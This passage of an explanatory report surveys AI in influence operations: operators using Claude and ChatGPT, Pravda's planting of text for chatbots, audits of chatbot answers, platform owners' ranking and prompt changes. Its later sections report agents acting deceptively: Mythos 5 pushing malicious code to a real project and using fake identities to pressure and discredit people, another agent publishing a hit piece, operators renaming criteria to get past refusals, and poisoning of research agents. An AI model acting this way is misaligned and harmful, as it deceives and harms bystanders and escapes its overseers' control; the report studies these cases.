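Anthropic found most of the operations with its own detection systems and investigations. It found the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Claude sometimes refused to help, but operators often found ways around its refusals. When it objected to scoring the radio station's staff on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude did not comply with a request to name real people as militants,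 which could have led the security forces to act against them.

Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to help edit articles. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, and a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them. The same person spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A reader who doubted a story and looked for a second source would have found another copy from the same desk.

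A calculation shows why this is effective. Suppose a reader thinks a story is as likely to be true as false, and that any given outlet would run it with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. Each independent report multiplies the odds that the story is true by 4, so one report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and three raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third outlets copied the first, the probability is still 80%, but a reader who thinks they reported independently will put it at about 98%.

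An operator can also remove the signs that would warn readers. In one of the cases linked to Russian state media, Claude had marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The Turkish company's fake Malaysian news site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets and removed their attribution. Only a few outlets need to take part, because ordinary news sites that copy one another for honest reasons can spread the material further.

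### Accounts run by AI agents

In all the cases described so far, people decided what to publish and AI sped up the work. A *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, republished by The Indian Express, describes campaigns that needed much less human attention. According to security researchers and unnamed US officials, operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents from freely available Chinese AI models. Hundreds of these agents then opened networks of fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

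The Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary people in big American cities, shared popular memes and attacked the Republican Party, often tagging journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. Private companies were behind the two Israeli campaigns. The sources traced one of them to IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the activity was an experiment to test the safety of AI models and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. Such an experiment could look like a campaign from outside, since both would involve fake accounts posting to real people.

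These campaigns resemble the simulated swarms that Menczer and others have warned about, but their reach was still small. Even if all 80,000 followers were different American adults, they would be about one in 3,000 of the adult population. Some may also have been fake accounts or duplicates. OpenAI gives a reason for caution about the 17,000 followers of another campaign's X account. The account was created in 2014 under a different name, used for three days, and then went unused for about a decade. That pattern is typical of a hijacked account, so the campaign may have acquired the followers along with the account.

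The choice of models may matter more than the number of followers. OpenAI and Anthropic caught the other campaigns partly because the operators sent their instructions to the companies' servers. A downloaded model runs on the operator's own computers, where no AI company can read the instructions or ban the account, so detection is left to the social platforms, which see only finished posts and account behaviour. In most of these campaigns, the operators had also switched off the safeguards.

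### Whether any of this changes opinion

AI can improve the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but whether they move public opinion is still an open question, as DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. None of these cases includes a measurement of what people thought before and after. The closest evidence is the study of Russia's fake Twitter accounts in 2016, which detected no effect. That was before such campaigns used AI, and Linvill thinks the technology has since made a real difference. He told KJZZ that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English natural enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Publication alone, however, does not show that readers changed their minds.

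Operators' own figures are close to worthless as evidence, because the people who report them want to impress a superior or a client. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could take credit for. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to measure the success of their comments. The Turkish company's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for a senior Malaysian official, but some could have come from the company's own fake accounts, since its software had a setting for how many artificial views to supply.

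The AI companies' reports include only the campaigns the companies caught. Careless operators are easier to catch, so undetected campaigns could be more skilful and more successful. But campaigns that reach many people attract attention, so the undetected ones may mostly be failures. The reports don't show which effect is larger.

The companies also have their own interests. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed Chinese-linked accounts that were stirring up opposition to American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. It conceded that the accounts were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices and local impacts, and it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. Exposing the campaign could still make genuine local opponents look as if foreigners had manipulated them.

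An American news site called The Wire by Acutus used software to draft and review its stories, and emailed people under the names of invented reporters to ask for interviews. One recipient became suspicious and forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston found that 69% of the site's 94 articles were entirely machine-generated, according to Tom's Hardware. The publication describes the site as linked to an OpenAI super PAC, a political group that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections.

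Followers, articles and ratings are also poor measures of persuasion because a campaign can have a strong effect on very few people. The supporters of the Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with the activist's contacts in the same style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The campaign rates only a 2 on the scale, but a conversation with a trusted friend is probably far more persuasive than a stranger's post or the unfamiliar AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The scale also doesn't capture networks such as Pravda, which publish largely so that search engines and chatbots will pick up their articles.

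Some campaigns had effects that didn't depend on public opinion. A Peruvian school held an event it would not otherwise have held, and the Bolivian government had to spend part of a crisis denying a recording. Officials can't easily ignore a rumour about the water supply, even if they suspect few people believe it.

Researchers could estimate the Iranian campaign's effect fairly cheaply by showing its articles to randomly chosen readers, measuring how much their opinions about the war changed compared with a control group's, and multiplying the result by the number of readers the outlets recorded. As a made-up example, if 100 articles each had 2,000 different readers and one in a hundred of those readers changed their minds, the campaign would have persuaded about 2,000 people worldwide in 15 months. That might still be good value for whoever paid, because using ChatGPT to write the pitches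 may have kept the cost of the whole campaign below that of one advertisement in a national newspaper.

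## Text planted for search engines and chatbots to repeat

Search engines and chatbots depend on web pages that anyone can publish, so outsiders can try to influence their results without being able to change Google's ranking software or a chatbot's instructions. *Search optimisation* means making pages rank higher, for instance by using the words people search for, making pages easy for crawlers to read and getting other sites to link to them. Most of it is ordinary marketing, but it also works for false stories, because a page can be popular and relevant without being true.

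A false story has little chance of ranking high in searches for "war in Ukraine", where it competes with thousands of news organisations. Its chances are much better in a *data void*, a query for which little reliable text exists. An outsider can also create a void and fill it by inventing something. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the case of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish pilot who died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military denied that it had an F-16 instructor of that name. Hardly anything online had mentioned the name before Russian state media spread the story, which several chatbots repeated as fact.

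Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through live search or training data. If the chatbot runs a live search, the text can appear in answers as soon as the search engine has indexed the page, and it drops out if someone blocks or deletes the page. For the text to affect answers through training, a developer has to collect the page, keep it after filtering and train a model on it, which can take many months. Any effect then lasts as long as the model is in use, and the developer can't simply delete it.

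### A news network with almost no readers

The best-known suspected example is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of pro-Kremlin news sites. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains. The sites target most of Europe and, more recently, parts of Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America, in dozens of languages. Software copies posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translates them, sometimes with errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The sites do no reporting of their own.

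The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project extrapolated it from ten randomly chosen sites, which published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. Output also varies over time. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or more than 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

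Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search box, and scrolling often doesn't work. The American Sunlight Project therefore concluded that the sites were most likely meant for machines, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training data. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

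This inference is reasonable, but the evidence also fits other explanations. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web so that people see the same claim in several places. The network might also look much the same if its managers were paid per article. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that this is Pravda's purpose.

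### Why two audits found 33% and 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat the network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots did so 33% of the time. They also wrote that 3.6 million articles were incorporated in the output of Western AI systems, but that is the number of articles the network publishes, and nobody knows how many of them any chatbot has used.

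UNITED24 Media reports that NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false stories, presenting each story as an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone with bad intentions. This produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of them, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*.

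Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions eight times each, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Cited Pravda |
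|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered by the press | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 |
| Reported only by pro-Kremlin sources | "Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?" | 160 | 20 |

The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's leading questions, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", presupposed that he had banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated that claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether the ban had happened, which more directly prompts a chatbot to check.

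In a third audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, tested chatbots on the war in Ukraine (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). According to the Odessa Journal, 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, with about 25% doing so for malicious prompts and just over 10% for neutral ones. If NewsGuard's results varied in the same way, its innocent questions would have produced false claims in slightly under 20% of answers, still well above 5%.

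Several other differences could account for the rest. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues say it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so the companies had time to fix the problem. This is hard to check because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product for blocking false claims.

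The chatbots also varied widely around the 8% average. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers, Grok in six, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims.

### Deliberate seeding or missing information

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. The chatbots cited it only on obscure ones, probably because they were using whatever they could find in a data void. An operator might target such voids, but Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

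That is good evidence that Pravda has not changed chatbots' answers about the war in general, but weaker evidence about intent. A network that publishes on everything will also fill information voids, even if its operators don't know where they are. The two explanations can both be true, because missing information makes a chatbot vulnerable and planted text exploits that vulnerability.

Voids are also more common in some languages than others. Sadeghi reports that tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots particularly likely to cite Pravda in Finnish, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Gaelic, where reliable text is scarcer. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their study could not detect differences between languages.

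### Tests in 2026

The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers served the group's interests by endorsing its claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning that the source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

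Demos tested raw models, some of them fairly old. OpenAI replied that the model in question had been retired and was never the one used in the public version of ChatGPT. A critic at flyingpenguin argues in *Haversack of RAG* that the test shows only that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, not that Russia tailored the websites to them. Demos's evidence of tailoring comes from an audit of the group's web pages, 98% of which let AI crawlers extract unlimited text (Miller, 2026, *AI Manipulation*). Many ordinary sites also let crawlers in, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for ordinary sites.

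GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those cases (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about 20% of all its answers).

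The 70% includes some quite good answers. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating as fact that Russia controlled the village. This story came from a ministry and large state news agencies, so chatbots could find it without anyone planting it for them. The high rates therefore show how badly chatbots can handle data voids, but not that grooming works.

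Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites appeared in its search results in 1 of 34 cases, down from 30. But the rate at which its answers agreed with the claims didn't clearly change. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating the same stories from other sites.

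### Writing for AI search

Companies also pay to get their products into AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 firms that offer *generative engine optimisation*, or GEO, which aims to make AI search tools use and cite a client's pages. An outsider can try to influence which pages a tool retrieves or how much its answer draws on them.

Many experiments leave out the retrieval step. Researchers give a model a set of pages, rewrite one of them and check whether the answer draws on it more. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, asked leading models to explain which sources they preferred, turned the explanations into rules and used software to rewrite pages to follow those rules. The answers then drew more on the rewritten pages.

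On the live web, however, an AI search tool has to find a page before it can repeat it. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods had no effect or did harm, while conventional search optimisation still worked. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports extremely little overlap in the sources that four AI search tools cited for the same prompt, so planted text that one tool repeats may never appear in another. The gap between Copilot and ChatGPT in the Pravda audit is consistent with this.

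Planted text can reach many AI-written reports if it is on a page that AI agents often retrieve. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that read many pages and write a report. On many common topics, the agents kept returning to the same user-written pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. A short text added to one such page turned up in 57% to 76% of the agents' searches on a topic, and 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. Ignoring all user-written pages prevented this but made the reports worse. The topics included antivirus software and restaurants. Pages on political questions may attract more watchful editors, who could remove planted text sooner.

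*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found links to the Pravda network on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A chatbot that blocks Pravda's own sites could still pick up its claims from Wikipedia or Community Notes.

AI summaries may be more vulnerable to planted text than ordinary search results are. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews and Gemini, and found that the AI tools were less likely to use popular sites, educational and government sites, and sites that block Google's AI crawler. A newspaper that blocks the crawler to protect its business may therefore make AI tools more likely to draw on propaganda sites that allow it. Since June 2026, Google has explicitly treated attempts to manipulate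 AI answers as spam, but McKaye (2026), in *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*, considers the rule almost unenforceable.

### What is known about training data

Live search is enough to explain the Pravda citations in all these audits. The evidence for an effect through training is much weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, but each monthly release has about two billion items.

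DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, by giving it the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced most of the article almost word for word, which shows that propaganda can get into a model. But RT had published the article openly, and a model that can complete a text from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the text's claims when someone asks about Ukraine.

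The test was inconclusive about Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The model also failed to reproduce text from a site run by the Russian operation Doppelganger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out of the training data, as the European project *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with Pravda's domains.

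DFRLab also cites research by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. In the main experiment, those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing how a model describes a war. Training text can also affect political answers in unexpected ways. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users and found that, when questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation and the Russian-oriented one was the best.

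Nobody seems to have shown that planted text changed a model's political answers through training. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a small model, one with Pravda's articles and one without, and asking both the same questions.

### From answers to opinions

There is also no direct evidence that planted text has changed users' opinions. One-sided AI summaries can shift attitudes in experiments, so an answer that repeats planted text could plausibly do the same. The total effect would depend on how many people see such answers. Suppose a million people a day ask chatbots about the war, one in a thousand asks about a claim that only Kremlin-aligned sites report, and a quarter of those get an answer that presents it as true. Then 250 people a day would get such an answer.

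Few people would ask a chatbot about biological laboratories in Armenia unprompted, so many of those who ask would already have come across the claim elsewhere. A chatbot that repeated it would confirm a rumour for someone trying to check it, which could matter more than the claim's first appearance in a feed. Researchers can't see these conversations, but AI companies can, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate figures on how people use chatbots.

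## Platform owners and AI agents as the source of influence

A platform's owner can change the system directly, while the people behind Pravda have to guess what a chatbot will pick up. Users see only the result of the owner's changes. Several such changes have become public, mostly because staff leaked them or users noticed something odd.

### TikTok's "heating" button

In January 2023 Forbes reported that TikTok staff could manually boost a video's views, a practice they called "heating". Its evidence came from company sources and internal documents, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. An employee entered the number of views a video should get, and the system delivered them. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* adds that TikTok often used heating to attract influencers and brands as partners. Some employees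 also heated their own videos or those of people close to them, against company policy, and one account gained more than three million views this way. Heated videos had no label, so viewers couldn't easily identify them, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret heating cheating button*.

TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos, saying it did so to add variety and introduce celebrities and new creators. eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* (2023) reports TikTok's statement that only a few people could approve promotion in the United States, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. According to the internal documents, promoted videos made up 1% to 2% of what people watched each day, a share at least 500 times as large.

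Both figures could be true if TikTok counted individual videos and the documents counted views. In that case, heated videos would have had, on average, at least 500 times the audience of the average video. TikTok's figure may also cover only the United States.

The motives in these reports are commercial or personal, but the same button could be used to promote a candidate's video. An outside audit would have trouble detecting this. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain TikTok's Republican skew in 2024, but a heated video collects real views and likes, so it would look popular in their data too.

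### Elon Musk's posts

The best-known report of an owner promoting himself, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, also dates from early 2023 and is based on interviews and internal documents. After Musk's post about the Super Bowl did worse than President Biden's, Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". According to the summary in Daily Maverick's *Musk forced algorithm change to help boost his tweets, platformer says* (2023), the engineers then exempted Musk's posts from filters meant to maintain the quality of feeds and boosted the posts by a factor of 1,000.

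That same day, users complained that Musk's posts were appearing throughout their feeds. Musk joked publicly about adjusting the "algorithm", but later denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels and blamed a bug affecting replies. When Twitter published part of its ranking code that March, readers found a label that marked posts by Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said the labels were used only to gather statistics, and removed them.

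The boost became public so quickly because it was enormous. If the engineers had raised the score of Musk's posts by only 20%, users probably wouldn't have noticed, and reporters would have had to rely entirely on staff willing to talk.

Two Australian academics, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, later studied engagement with Musk's posts without help from insiders. They compared the posts before and after 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Views per post rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, more than for the other prominent accounts they examined. In their abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, they suggest that X changed something at platform level. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* describes the findings as preliminary.

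The date is a problem for this explanation. Musk made the endorsement shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump, and both events that day would have made people more interested in Musk's posts. Comparing Musk's account with others controls for a general rise in interest in the election, but not for a rise in interest in Musk, who soon became one of the campaign's biggest donors.

The second part of the study is more suggestive. Both Republican-leaning and Democrat-leaning accounts gained engagement after 13 July, but the Republican-leaning ones gained more views, and Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* reports that the gap widened towards the end of October. Likes and reposts showed no similar gap. If the Republican-leaning accounts' posts had become more appealing, their likes and reposts should have grown more too, so the pattern fits X's system showing those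 posts to more people. The sample was small, though, and Graham and Andrejevic complain that X has become harder for researchers to study. X's records could show whether anyone changed the ranking on 13 July.

### What Grok's instructions said

Owners can change a chatbot far more easily than they can change a feed. A chatbot's *system prompt* is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives before every conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added the line without approval. xAI removed it.

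Three months later, Grok began replying to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had helped spread. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change on 14 May 2025 that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews of changes and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

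Nobody outside xAI can check either explanation. If both are true, then on two occasions a single employee was able to change what Grok told the public about politics. The South African replies were easy to notice because they appeared under posts about baseball. The February instruction was much better suited to covert influence, because an answer with a few sources missing looks like any other answer. Users discovered it only because Grok showed them its reasoning and instructions.

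Publishing the prompts makes outside tests easier, such as the one in which Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a slant to a single line. But published prompts don't show what a model has learned in training. That limited what the prompt could explain in July 2025, when the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering users who asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the system prompt that called for it. He guessed that Grok looked up the posts because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

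The company similarly explained that Grok had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and had then looked for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. The company changed the instructions to stop this. If this explanation is right, nobody ordered Grok to repeat Musk's opinions, but users who asked for Grok's view could still have got Musk's. Finke and Casper measured Grok's partiality towards xAI, and it is also unclear whether anyone intended that.

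### Inquiries into X and new owners for TikTok

Prosecutors and regulators can demand internal records that researchers never see. The Paris prosecutor's office began looking into X in January 2025 after complaints, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel about bias in its algorithm. It handed the case to the police that July and later widened it to cover Grok posts that denied the Holocaust. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. X denies wrongdoing and calls the case political. The search was a way to gather evidence and does not show that prosecutors have found bias.

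The European Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data, but not for political ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to X's recommendation systems, including a planned switch to one based on Grok. The part of the fine about data access may matter most here, since better access would let outsiders repeat studies like Graham and Andrejevic's with proper records.

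A joint venture took over TikTok's US business that same month. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept just under 20%. The new company said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

Within days, some users complained that TikTok was hiding videos critical of the government's immigration raids. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a review. A power failure could well cause failed uploads and videos with no views, and people were watching for censorship because Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. The retraining could have a more lasting effect than such a fault, because a system retrained on different data may develop a different political lean even if no owner intends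 it. Researchers can use Ibrahim and colleagues' 2024 audit to compare the old algorithm with the new one, though changes in the news since then would complicate the comparison.

### An AI agent with invented supporters

AI agents have also tried to sway people when nobody had asked them to. The most serious documented case took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times. It deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

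In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the simulated network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project belonging to a real developer unconnected to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted a change containing malicious code, then used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

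Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the code and warned the maintainer. In response, the agent commented from a second fake account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It also passed off the problem as an honest mistake and pretended to fix it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

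The agent used the methods of an influence operation on one person. It made a view look more popular than it was and attacked a critic's credibility. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

In ten of the 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Some coordination arose without an operator planning it, whereas Schroeder and colleagues warned of swarms coordinated by their operators.

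The conditions made such behaviour more likely. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

### What the October replays found

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had mistaken them for characters in a simulation, the case would show confusion more than dishonesty. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested for this mistake on behalf of AISI by replaying the episode. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence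 that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in a fully simulated environment.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

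The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored the conclusion that let the model continue, which they interpret as a form of motivated reasoning.

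They also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the original case was a fluke.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
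| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The percentages measure attacks rather than attempts to persuade people, so they are only a rough guide to how often an agent would deceive people. GPT-5.5 never went through with an attack, mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

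Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). When Anthropic restarted the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

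Anthropic and AISI agree that newer Claude models behaved much better but differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in crediting its training.

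The agent's motive is the most important point for public opinion. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. The maintainer's opinion was useful to it only for getting the code approved. An agent told to "get this petition to 10,000 signatures" might likewise invent supporters to complete the task, not to promote the petition's cause. This is a guess, since all the scenarios were about cybersecurity.

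### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

In an earlier case outside any test, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of acting out of insecurity. It later posted an apology.

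Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He later estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. Commenters aren't a random sample, but the post evidently convinced some people. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute, but had to retract its article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh.

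The agent didn't hide that it was an AI, but its operator's identity was hidden. An anonymous person later claimed to be the operator and denied ordering the attack. By this account, the operator had given the agent a written personality that included strong opinions and a refusal to back down, but the agent chose the target itself. If the account is false, this was an ordinary smear by a person who used the agent as cover. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the account is true.

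### Models trained to win an audience

The agents in these two cases turned to deception or personal attacks after they were blocked. Simply rewarding a model for popularity during training can also make it more deceptive. Batu El and James Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on factual material. Another AI model, playing a range of people, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winning texts. They then had a separate model check the texts for false or misleading content.

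| Task | Gain with the simulated audience | Change in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election messages | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
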